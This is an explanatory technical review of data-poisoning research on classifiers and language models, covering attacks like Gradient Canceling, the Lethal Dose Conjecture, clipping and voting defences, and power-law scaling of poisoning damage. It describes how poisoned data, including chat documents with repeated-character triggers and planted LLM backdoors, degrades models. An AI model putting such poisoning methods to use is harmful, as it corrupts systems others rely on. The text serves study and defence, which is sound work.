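Earlier attacks had looked stronger partly because researchers tested them on small datasets. One had been effective with 1,000 MNIST training images, but it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points when Lu and colleagues used the full training set. In a separate test on two of the digits, they kept the poison at 3% of the clean data and found that attacks became less effective as the training set grew.

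#### Aiming for a chosen set of weights

The same researchers soon found a stronger attack, which they called Gradient Canceling. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first damaged a trained network's weights directly to obtain a bad model as their target. They then adjusted the poisoned images until the images' gradients at the target cancelled those of the clean data, which makes the target a stationary point.

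Because the target is fixed, the attacker can do all of this before training begins. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10 after retraining.

| Attack | 2.9% poison | 9.1% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 attack | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| Gradient Canceling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |

Even when half the training data was poison, the network was still right about 77% of the time, partly because the chosen target was only 21.69 points less accurate than the clean network. A less accurate target would generally require more poison. The loss at 2.9% poison more than doubled from the earlier paper to the later one, so the earlier figure partly reflected a weak attack. Neither result is an upper limit on the damage fixed poison can do.

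Some of this damage may depend on invalid inputs. On MNIST, 2.9% poison reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by 9.55 points with unrestricted pixel values and by 5.87 points with valid ones.

#### How much poison a target needs

For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues calculated the least poison that can hold a model at a given target $\theta$. Let $g$ be the average honest gradient there. The inner product of $\theta$ with any poison's gradient is at least about −0.28, the limit that also weakened Hoang's theorem. The poisons can cancel the honest gradients only if

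$$\frac{P}{H} \ge \frac{\theta^T g}{0.28}.$$

Suppose two thirds of the honest labels are 1 and the features are unrelated to the labels. A clean model then gives every example a 2/3 probability of having label 1. To raise that probability to 4/5, the attacker needs at least 0.66 poisoned examples per honest example, however extreme the poisoned examples are. This minimum does not apply when $\theta^T g$ is negative, as it is for some targets less confident than the clean model.

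An attacker therefore needs less poison if the target model is less confident. Halving all of a logistic model's parameters makes it less confident without changing which classes it predicts. On MNIST, halving the target's parameters reduced the poison required to reach it from 1.15 to 0.54 poisoned images per clean image. It also increased the accuracy loss from 23 to 44 percentage points at 2.9% poison, which is too little to reach either target.

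For neural networks, a similar formula gives the minimum amount of poison needed, but using that much does not guarantee that the attack will succeed. The two-class formula, which predicted the experimental results best, gives about 1.29 poisons per clean image for the ResNet-18 target. The strict minimum for ten classes is about a quarter of that. But as the table shows, an attacker can do considerable harm with far less poison than it takes to reach the target.

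### Larger networks lost more but still did better

These experiments used several kinds of model, so they allow a rough comparison by model size. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 more than that of a small convolutional network, but ResNet-18 remained far more accurate.

| Model | Clean data | 2.9% poison | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 69.44% | 65.15% | 4.29 |
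| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 89.41% | 5.54 |

The poisoned ResNet-18 was still more accurate than the small network trained on clean data. This matches case B in the earlier table of invented losses, where poison harms the large model without removing its advantage.

Gradient Canceling gave a similar result on MNIST. With 2.9% poison, logistic regression, which has 7,850 parameters, fell from 92.35% to 69.38%. A fully connected network with at least 600,000 parameters fell from 98.04% to 91.94%. Here the larger model both lost less accuracy and ended up more accurate.

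Hoang's linear models showed the opposite pattern, but the settings differ. Hoang's attacker sent new gradients at every step, while the attacker here had to fix the poison in advance. The models here also differed in design as well as size, and the attacker made separate poison for each. A better test would vary only the width of one network. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi did not vary the size of their network, so their results do not show whether a smaller one would have kept its accuracy under the same poison.

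### Clipping gradients and adding noise

If poisoned examples tend to have unusual gradients, a developer could try to make all gradients more alike, which is called gradient shaping. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with a method designed to protect privacy, which clips long gradients and then adds random noise.

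In the tests, poisoned gradients were usually longer than clean ones and often pointed in a different direction. Clipping reduces the difference in length, and noise makes it harder for several poisons to push the model in the same direction.

They first trained logistic regression to tell dresses from coats in FashionMNIST, with up to 40 poisons per 100 clean images, a poison rate of 29%. With randomly changed labels at the highest rate, the undefended model lost 2.8% of its clean accuracy. Clipping cut this loss to 1.1%.

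Clipping did not help against a stronger attack that combined thousands of copies of one coat image with copies of two dress images. The undefended model lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and a model trained with one of the clipping thresholds lost 21.7%. Clipping limits the influence of each copy, but the influence of thousands of identical copies still adds up. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic because the developer could easily find and remove the duplicates. Adding noise gave no further protection against either attack.

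Noise was more useful against targeted poisoning, but it could be expensive. These were the results in three of the tests:

| Task and attack | Defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one poison | Clipping | 50% | 21% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, one poison | Clipping and noise | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Shopping records, several poisons | Clipping and noise | 100% | 7% | 75% |

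On the shopping records, clipping alone lowered the model's accuracy by only about 1%, but the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time, though it needed about five poisons on average instead of one or two. Hong and colleagues attribute the large loss of accuracy from noise partly to the noise's fixed size. Clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so the same noise obscures more of the useful signal late in training. The researchers suggest reducing the noise as the gradients shrink.

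Other defences had drawbacks too. Lu and colleagues tested one that splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that each poisoned example can affect only one vote. On MNIST, a poison rate of about 0.8% lowered the accuracy of an undefended convolutional network by 2.77 percentage points. Splitting the data into 1,200 parts reduced that loss to 1.66 points but lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 95.53%, a larger loss than the attack had caused in the undefended network.

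## The conjecture that data-hungry tasks tolerate less poison

Hoang's theorem relates an attacker's power to the number of parameters. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) relates it instead to how much clean data a task needs. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learning method needs to usually classify a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than order N/n poisons and still get that input right.

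If the dataset has N = 1,000,000 examples and learning the answer takes at least n = 1,000, the tolerance is on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 examples contains about one poisoned example, so a sample just large enough to learn the answer is probably contaminated. If n were 10,000, the tolerance would fall to the order of 100.

The attacker in the conjecture knows how honest data are distributed and can both add poisoned examples and remove honest ones. The dose includes both additions and removals. The attack succeeds if the model does no better on the input than random guessing.

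### Memorisation, a case with a proof

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs, each with one of ten labels, and knowing one input's label doesn't help predict the others. A model can learn these labels only by memorising them.

1. A model that has seen the input knows its label, and otherwise it guesses and is right a tenth of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it must have seen the input with probability 8/9, which takes about 2,200 random examples.
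2. A dataset of a million examples contains the input about 1,000 times. If the attacker removes those examples, the model has to guess.
3. With m inputs instead of 1,000, n is of order m and the attacker needs about N/m removals. The dose is therefore of order N/n, as the conjecture predicts.

An attacker who can only add examples could split the evidence evenly by submitting 1,000 copies of the input with a wrong label.

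Wang and colleagues also proved the conjecture for a much easier task, in which the inputs are already sorted into k groups and the model only has to learn each group's name. Learning the names takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat any method by swapping two of the names throughout the data, which changes about 2N/k examples.

### Noisy labels

The general argument for the conjecture resembles the earlier example of two datasets that no algorithm can tell apart. Suppose two sources of honest data imply different answers for an input but differ in only a share δ of their examples. An attacker can make data from one source look like data from the other by changing about δN of the N examples. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the sources apart.

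The conjecture follows if order 1/δ examples are also enough. They are enough for memorisation, but some tasks need order 1/δ². The paper's result for classes with Gaussian features doesn't show how many examples are enough either, because it gives only a minimum for n.

The conjectured limit is too low for tasks with very noisy labels. If 55% of the labels for an input are correct, identifying the majority label with 90% confidence takes about 160 clean examples, so N/n is about 6,000 for a million examples. But about 550,000 of the million labels would be correct, so an attacker would have to change about 50,000 to overturn the majority. If only 50.5% of the labels are correct, N/n falls to about 60, while the attacker still has to change about 5,000. The limit may hold where labels are reliable, but Wang and colleagues have no general proof even for that case.

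### Voting among many models

Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data can reach a tolerance of order N/n, although this defence greatly reduced the clean accuracy of Lu and colleagues' MNIST network. Suppose a million examples are split into 1,000 parts, and 900 of the resulting models classify an input correctly while the other 100 all give the same wrong answer. The attacker then needs about 400 added poisons, one per part, to produce a tie.

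If models can learn from less data, a defender can split the training set into more parts and so get more votes. Wang and colleagues improved data efficiency by training on altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, models then reached similar accuracy with half the data, and the number of poisons that the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled. On a set of traffic signs, models needed between a quarter and a third of the data, and the number of poisons withstood more than tripled.

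### Complexity is not the number of parameters

A more expressive model can fit more patterns, so it may need more examples to rule out the wrong patterns. If a developer switched to a model that needed 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, a million examples would supply 100 votes instead of 1,000, and the defence would tolerate about a tenth as much poison.

However, n in the conjecture depends on the task and the most data-efficient method for it, not on the developer's model. Adding parameters need not change n. For example, replacing every weight with the sum of two weights doubles the number of parameters, but the model can still represent exactly the same functions. A large network that has already learned good features from clean data may even need fewer examples for a new task than a small network trained from scratch.

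Learning theorists often measure the expressiveness of a class of two-way classifiers by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot do this for any set of four points.

For linear classifiers with a constant term, the VC dimension d equals the number of parameters, but the two can be very different in other classes. A classifier that outputs the sign of $\sin(\theta x)$ has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because for every n there is a set of n inputs that can be given any labelling by choosing a suitable θ.

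### How often an attacker can spoil a chosen input

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who learns which input the model will face before changing a share ε of the training data. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dε. The error can be this large when d unrelated inputs each make up a share ε of the data, because the attacker can overwrite every example of whichever one the model will face.

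Often no classifier in the class is perfect. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the attacker can then force an error that exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by an amount of order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. It also gives a learning method that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound starts with a single input whose labels are a mixture of 0s and 1s. Suppose ε is 0.01%, so √ε is 1%. A good learner must usually predict 0 when 49% of the labels are 1, and usually predict 1 when 51% are. That range contains 100 steps of 0.02 percentage points. The learner's probability of predicting 1 must rise from near zero to near one across them, so at least one step must change it by about one percentage point. From the midpoint of that step, an attacker can reach either end by shifting the share of 1s by 0.01 points.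 With d equally common inputs, the attacker can use all the poison on examples of the target input, which raises the poison rate among those examples to dε and the excess error to order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$.

#### Why the learner needs randomness

A learner that always gives the same answer for the same data does far worse. Suppose each label for an input has a 50% chance of being 1, and the learner takes a majority vote over a million of these labels. The number of 1s will nearly always be within 1,500 of 500,000, so an attacker who can change 0.15% of the labels can almost always choose the result. This brings the error close to 100%, compared with 50% for the best possible classifier.

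Voting over a random sample of 10,000 labels limits the effect of poisoning. At a poison rate of 0.01%, only about one changed label lands in the sample, and it affects the result only if the vote is almost tied, which happens roughly 1% of the time. For other classes, Chornomaz and colleagues' learner picks a classifier at random, favouring those with fewer errors on the data, so a small change to the data only slightly changes each classifier's chance of being picked. They also proved that a suitably designed learner can keep the same guarantee even if the attacker knows its random choices in advance.

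The constants in these results are loose. If dε is one in a million, $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is 0.1%, but the theorem only places the excess error between 0.003% and 53%.

### Harming one input and harming the average

In these results, the attacker sees each input first and can prepare different poison for it. An availability attack can be much harder because it has to use one set of poisons against every input.

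Suppose the class contains a perfect classifier and the attacker adds P poisons to H honest examples. The perfect classifier makes at most P mistakes on the combined data. If the developer picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes, that classifier also makes at most P, so its error on the honest examples is at most P/H. With enough data, its error on new inputs is also at most about P/H, whatever the VC dimension. No method can guarantee much less. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the classic result that no learner can guarantee an average error below α once the poison rate reaches α/(1+α). At 1% poison, this rules out any guarantee below about 1.01%.

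The table gives these rates for ε = 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| VC dimension | Chosen input, perfect classifier exists | Chosen input, no perfect classifier (excess error) | Average error, perfect classifier exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 0.01% |

The memorisation example shows why the columns differ. An attacker with 1,000 changes can spoil any one of the 1,000 inputs, so every input is vulnerable. But the changes that spoil one input don't affect the other 999, so average accuracy falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

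Wang and colleagues suggested combining the doses for individual inputs into a dose for a whole test set. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues object that this can overstate the power of availability attacks, because different inputs may need different poisons. They add that many attackers can only insert examples, while the conjecture also lets them remove examples.

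As evidence, they point to CIFAR-10, where voting among 500 models guarantees no accuracy at 0.5% poison. At 3%, Gradient Canceling, the strongest attack they knew of, left an undefended network about 81% accurate. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because at 0.5% the attacker has 250 poisoned samples, enough to spoil half of the 500 models, so the guarantee disappears by construction. The 81% also comes from only one attack, and a better one might do more harm.

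#### Some inputs are easier to spoil

The conjecture sets a separate dose for each input because some inputs are easier to learn than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that attack success varied widely between images in CIFAR-10. Their attacker made barely visible changes to 1% of the training images to get one test image misclassified as a chosen class. For pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on images that clean models had often misclassified during training, but 47% of the time on those they had classified most consistently.

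For dogs, the attack nearly always worked on both groups at 1% poison, but at 0.1% it succeeded 66% of the time on the inconsistently classified images and 26% on the others. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models that had not learned the task well. How consistently an image is classified during training is only a rough substitute for n, so these experiments do not test the conjectured N/n rule itself.

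### Datasets that resist poisoning

Some datasets withstand availability attacks even without a defence. Suya and colleagues ran the leading attacks on linear classifiers, adding three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The table gives the worst result for each task with a support vector machine, a common linear classifier.

| Task | Error on clean data | Increase from poison (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
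|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam emails) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data along the direction that the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and the permitted range is how far apart two allowed data points can be. The resistant datasets had well-separated classes, and their permitted ranges left little room for extreme poisoned points. Suya and colleagues computed the ratios only from examples that the clean model classified correctly, which matters for Adult because its initial error was high.

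A classifier with low error on clean data could still be vulnerable to poison. When the researchers removed the 3% of emails closest to the boundary between spam and ordinary mail, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poison still raised the error by 33 points, about ten times the poison rate and far above the P/H limit. That limit applies when the developer can find the classifier with the fewest mistakes, but finding it often takes too long. Ordinary training instead minimises a loss that grows with the size of each mistake, so a few extreme poisoned examples can outweigh many clean ones.

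Suya and colleagues bound the damage to linear classifiers in two steps:

1. The poisoned model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total is no higher than the clean model's total on the same data.
2. For a support vector machine, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error rate on clean data cannot exceed its average loss there.

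If the clean model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and at most 3 on any permitted poison, three poisons per 100 clean examples can raise the error to at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 3, or 11%. If a permitted poison could have a loss of 40, the bound would exceed 100% and so would not limit the error.

In a test on the digits 1 and 7, tripling the permitted range of pixel values doubled the damage, from 2.2 to 4.4 points. The clean data, and therefore the conjecture's n, stayed the same, so n cannot explain the difference.

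Better features also helped. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks already trained on clean images. Poison did less harm when the features came from a deeper network or one that had trained for longer, even if that network's training images included no trucks or ships. In this setting, a larger network made the final classifier more resistant, but the developer needed clean data for the earlier training.

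## How language-model loss rises with the share of corrupted text

Developers collect far more web text for language models than anyone can check, so some of it is bound to be junk or poison. Halder and colleagues measured how much general harm a given share does. They compared Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, across models trained at different poison rates, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

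$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Doubling the poison rate doubles the damage if the exponent $a$ is 1 and quadruples it if $a$ is 2. The constant $C$ is the value the curve would reach at $ε = 1$. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and both $a$ and $C$ changed with model size and training length.

### The training runs

The clean text came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and the models followed the design of OLMo, an open family of language models. Each poisoned document was a short chat in which the user's message contained a trigger, one unusual character repeated ten times. In some runs the assistant replied with gibberish generated from 256 random bytes, and in others with a French translation of the first 300 tokens of an English document.

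The researchers kept all the clean documents and inserted poisoned ones at random positions until the poison reached the chosen share of tokens. The trigger could have planted a backdoor, but the power law describes only perplexity on clean text. General damage takes more poison than a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 poisoned documents (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

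| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.7 billion | 64 |
| 388 million | 12.8 billion | 33 |
| 490 million | 13.9 billion | 28 |
| 774 million | 16.5 billion | 21 |
| 1,287 million | 39.9 billion | 31 |

The token budgets follow a formula from earlier research on scaling, except for the largest model. The formula gives that model about 20 billion tokens, but the paper lists twice that, and the number of training steps matches the higher figure.

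Both $a$ and C were higher for larger models at the end of these budgets, but some of this apparent effect of size may come from how long each model trained relative to its size. Tokens per parameter fell from 64 to 21 across the first four models, and $a$ and C also drifted as a single model trained.

### When a larger model loses more

If $a$ and C both rise with size, the larger model loses less than the smaller one at low poison rates and more at high ones. With subscripts S and L for the smaller and larger model, the two curves cross at

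$$\varepsilon^* = \left(\frac{C_S}{C_L}\right)^{1/(a_L - a_S)}.$$

Halder and colleagues give their fitted values only in graphs, so the values in this example are invented. The smaller model has $a$ = 0.9 and C = 1, and the larger has $a$ = 1.2 and C = 3. The curves then cross at a poison rate of about 2.6%.

| Poison rate | Perplexity rise, smaller model | Perplexity rise, larger model |
|---|---|---|
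| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 2.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 18.9% |

The crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If the larger model's exponent were 1.0 instead of 1.2, the curves would cross at 0.0017%, and the larger model would lose more at almost any realistic poison rate. Estimating the crossing point therefore requires precise fits, preferably to data from poison rates on both sides of it.

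Even above the crossing point, the larger model may still have the lower perplexity, because it started from a lower one.

### Why smooth theory predicts damage proportional to ε²

A fractional exponent is surprising because a simple argument gives exactly 2:

1. Training on the mixture minimises (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poison loss.
2. At the best clean parameters the clean gradient is zero, so only the poison pushes the model away, with a force proportional to ε. The parameters move a distance proportional to ε.
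3. The clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move of length ε raises it by an amount proportional to ε².

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, with clean loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and poison loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data is poisoned, the mixed loss is lowest at $\theta = \varepsilon$, where the clean loss is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. A poison rate of 1% therefore adds 0.00005 to the clean loss, and 2% adds 0.0002.

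Extra parameters change the constant but not the exponent. If the poison's gradient at the clean optimum has length $\|g\|$ and the curvature is $k$ in every direction, the added loss is about $\varepsilon^2\|g\|^2/(2k)$. This is the earlier formula for a leftover gradient, whose length here is $\varepsilon\|g\|$.

Halder and colleagues prove a general version, which they call the analyticity barrier. An analytic function equals its own power series, which contains only whole powers. If the losses are analytic and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction, the damage can contain terms in $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon^3$ and so on, but no fractional powers such as $\varepsilon^{1.3}$.

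The proof assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the poison's content does not depend on ε. Real pre-training stops early and uses finite data, so even a clean model does not exactly minimize the held-out loss. A small shift in its parameters caused by the poison then changes the loss in proportion to ε.

A sum of ε and ε² terms can look like a fractional power over a limited range. For the curve 0.5ε + 5ε², the local exponent is 1.09 at a poison rate of 1% and 1.5 at 10%. A single power law fitted between those rates would have an exponent between these two values, although the curve contains only whole powers. Halder and colleagues consider such a linear term, but argue that it cannot explain the exponents of their larger models. They propose heavy-tailed data as the explanation instead.

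### How heavy tails change the exponent

In the paper's heavy-tailed model, the size of an honest example exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-q}$. For $q$ = 2, one example in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. A smaller $q$ means a heavier tail.

A developer who clips such data at a level τ faces a trade-off. A low τ discards information in the rare, large honest examples, while a high τ lets each poison pull harder. Say that clipping shifts the learned parameters by $\tau^{-\beta}$ and poison shifts them by $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$, where β and γ are positive constants. The two shifts are equal at $\tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, where each is $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Loss grows with the square of the shift, so the damage has the exponent

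$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}.$$

If β and γ are both 1 and the poison rate is 1%, the best τ is 10. Each shift is then 0.1, and the damage is of order 0.01, compared with 0.0001 under the ε² rule. When the tail is thin, clipping removes very little, so β is large and the exponent approaches 2 again.

The fractional exponent appears only if the developer chooses a new τ for each poison rate. At a fixed τ, the shift from clipping stays the same, the shift from poison is proportional to ε, and the damage again contains only whole powers of ε.

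### Two exponents in a solvable model

Halder and colleagues calculated the exact damage from poisoning in a form of linear regression with D parameters and N examples (they write P and D, respectively). Each example has one feature, drawn at random from the D available. Honest examples have heavy-tailed sizes. Poisoned examples have ordinary features, but their labels are shifted by an amount proportional to τ that is small enough to escape clipping.

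The exponent depends on how many examples each feature receives.

**Ample data.** Suppose there are 100 features and a million examples, of which 1% are poison. Each feature receives about 10,000 examples, including about 100 poisons. The honest examples dilute the poison, so every weight shifts by about ετ. Clipping shifts it by about $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. The damage is roughly

$$\left(\tau^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon\tau\right)^2,$$

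which is smallest at a τ of order $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$ and then has the exponent $2 - 2/q$.

**Proportional regime.** Now suppose there are 500,000 features and a million examples, of which 100 are poison. Most features receive no poison. A feature that does receive one has only about two honest examples to counter it, so its weight moves by an amount of order τ and its squared error is of order τ². The poison rate determines how many features suffer this error, but does not make the error on each one smaller. The damage is roughly

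$$\tau^{-q} + \varepsilon\tau^2,$$

which is smallest at a τ of order $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$ and then has the exponent $q/(q+2)$.

For $q$ = 2 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the best τ with ample data is about 100, and the damage is of order 10⁻⁴. In the proportional regime, the best τ is about 10, and the damage is of order 10⁻², a hundred times as much. These figures, like the table, omit constants.

| $q$ | Exponent, ample data | Exponent, proportional regime | Damage at ε = 10⁻⁴, ample data | Damage at ε = 10⁻⁴, proportional regime |
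|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.6 | 0.000005 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

As the tail gets thinner, the ample-data exponent approaches 2 and the proportional exponent approaches 1. For extremely heavy tails, with $q$ below about 1.24, the ample-data exponent is instead the smaller one. Simulations matched both formulas for $q$ between 1.5 and 4. At $q$ = 2, the measured exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the number of parameters per example grew.

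The regime changes at a poison rate ε of about D/N. Since ε is P/N, this is where the number of poisons, P, is about equal to the number of parameters, D. When there are fewer poisons than parameters, most weights are unaffected and a few have large errors, but when there are many more, every weight has a small error.

Enlarging this model on a fixed dataset can therefore make the same poison rate much more harmful. A smaller model may still do worse overall, because all the features have the same true weight and ignoring half of them discards half the signal. With $q$ = 2, ten examples per feature and a scaled true weight of 0.5, this would add 0.25 to the loss, far more than poisoning damage of order 0.01.

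### The hypothesised link to real training

Halder and colleagues suggest that the limited length of language-model training has a similar effect to clipping the data at a level τ chosen to suit the poison rate, which developers do not do. They approximate the loss near a late checkpoint by a bowl with a different curvature λ in each direction. After training for a time T, measured as the sum of the learning rates, the model has covered a share $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$ of the distance to the optimum in a direction of curvature λ. At T = 100, that share is practically 100% if λ is 1, but 9.5% if λ is 0.001.

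Limited training time therefore leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned. Longer training learns more of the clean signal in those directions, but it also gives poison more influence there, because the loss rises little when poison shifts the parameters along a flat direction.

This produces a fractional exponent only if nearly flat directions are common enough to form a heavy tail. The researchers tested this on one model with 168 million parameters, trained on three billion tokens. The share of directions with curvature below $x$ grew roughly as $x^{0.3}$, so lowering the threshold tenfold only cut the share by about half. The measurement covered curvatures down to a few hundred-millionths of the largest.

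This supports one of the theory's assumptions, for one model. The theory also depends on assumptions about how the clean signal and the poison's influence spread across the flat directions, and Halder and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have not confirmed several of its assumptions. With the paper's neutral choices for the unmeasured quantities, the predicted exponent is $2 - 2/(2+\alpha) \approx 1.13$, where α is the measured 0.3. Halving the poison rate would then cut the damage by 54%, compared with 75% under the ε² rule.

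Even if those assumptions hold, the theory does not quite describe the experiments. It predicts a pure fractional power only if training time grows as ε shrinks, but the researchers fitted each curve to models trained for about the same time. At a fixed training time, every term in their approximation is proportional to ε or ε². If all the terms raise the loss, the local exponent lies between 1 and 2 and changes with ε. It is 1.5 where the ε and ε² terms contribute equally. The researchers assume that their training times were close to the time at which the fractional law appears.

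The solvable model also suggests that the law should change at very low poison rates, once ε falls below the ratio of parameters to examples. Halder and colleagues found that the law held more consistently at low rates for larger models, which they suggest are further into the ample-data regime. By raw counts, however, the larger models mostly had less data per parameter. Parameters amounted to 1.6% of training tokens for the smallest model and 4.7% for the 774-million-parameter one. The explanation could still be right, because the theory uses effective numbers of parameters and examples, which may differ greatly from the raw counts.

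### What the damage costs in model size

A rise in perplexity is easier to judge as a loss of model size. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, estimates the loss of a clean model with D parameters trained on N tokens:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{D^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{N^{0.28}}.$$

A 5% rise in perplexity adds ln 1.05, or 0.049, to the loss. For a model with 774 million parameters, the size term is 0.386. Adding 0.049 gives 0.435, the size term of a model with about 545 million parameters. The poisoned model therefore has about the same loss as a clean model 30% smaller, trained on the same amount of data.

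| Actual parameters | Equivalent clean model, 1% rise | 5% rise | 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 130 million | 111 million | 93 million |
| 774 million | 718 million | 545 million | 405 million |
| 70 billion | 50 billion | 18 billion | 7.5 billion |

Each additional parameter lowers a model's loss by less than the one before, so a small rise in loss cancels the benefit of many parameters. The same percentage rise cancels the benefit of a larger share of the parameters in a larger model.

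The law also shows how much damage it would take for the larger of two poisoned models to become the worse one. At equal data, a clean model with 388 million parameters has a perplexity about 10.8% higher than a clean one with 774 million. Under the same poison, the larger model falls behind only if

$$\frac{1+\Delta_L}{1+\Delta_S} > 1.108.$$

With the invented exponents and constants from the earlier example, the larger model stops outperforming the smaller one at a poison rate of about 15%, where its perplexity has risen by 31% and the smaller model's by 18%. Between 2.6% and 15%, the larger model degrades more but still performs better.

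DeepMind's constants come from different text and models, so they give only rough conversions for these runs. It would be more reliable to train clean models of several sizes on the same text and find the one that matches the poisoned model. The clean runs by Halder and colleagues do not quite provide this comparison, because their smaller models were also trained on less data.

### Lost text and random noise

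Some of the measured damage may come from the loss of clean text rather than from what the poison contains. The two models in each pair trained on the same number of tokens, so the poisoned one had less clean text. At a poison rate of 10%, the 774-million-parameter model would train on 14.85 billion clean tokens instead of 16.5 billion. By the Chinchilla law, that alone raises perplexity by about 1.7%. At 1% poison, the increase is 0.16%, so this part of the damage is almost exactly proportional to ε even without heavy tails. Training a clean model on 10% less text would show how much of the total damage comes from this loss.

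*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) adds a quality score to the Chinchilla formula and tests it by injecting different amounts of noise into the training data of translation and language models. Loss changed predictably with quality, and the models tolerated moderate corruption. The effective amount of data fell proportionally less than quality did. If a 10% drop in quality removed 10% of the effective data, the 774-million-parameter model's perplexity would rise by about 1.7%, as in the previous calculation. With a smaller drop in effective data, the rise would be smaller.

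If corruption only reduces the effective amount of data in a law of this form, the model-size term stays the same, so the larger of two models always has the lower loss on the same corrupted text. Such a law can describe mild damage well, but it cannot describe a case where poison makes the larger model worse than the smaller one.

Random noise might do little harm, and *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) offers a reason. The paper reports on GPT-2 models pre-trained on web text containing 5% random noise. It treats next-token prediction as a classification task in which the preceding text is the input and the next token is the label. If gibberish never follows ordinary text, adding it does not change the correct prediction for any ordinary input.

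Corrupted training text would raise an ideal model's loss on a clean document only at the start, before there was enough text to identify the document as clean. If 5% of documents were gibberish, the model would have to assign 5% of its initial probability to gibberish, which would add −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss on the first token of a clean document. Averaged over 500 tokens, the increase is about 0.0001 per token.

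The poison used by Halder and colleagues was just as easy to recognise, since every poisoned document contained the trigger. A perfect model would have lost almost no performance, so the damage to their models must have come from limited capacity, data or training time.

### Repeated text

Ordinary text can also do harm if it is repeated too often. Hernandez, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text with a small part repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up about 10% of the training tokens, reduced an 800-million-parameter model's performance to that of a 400-million-parameter model.

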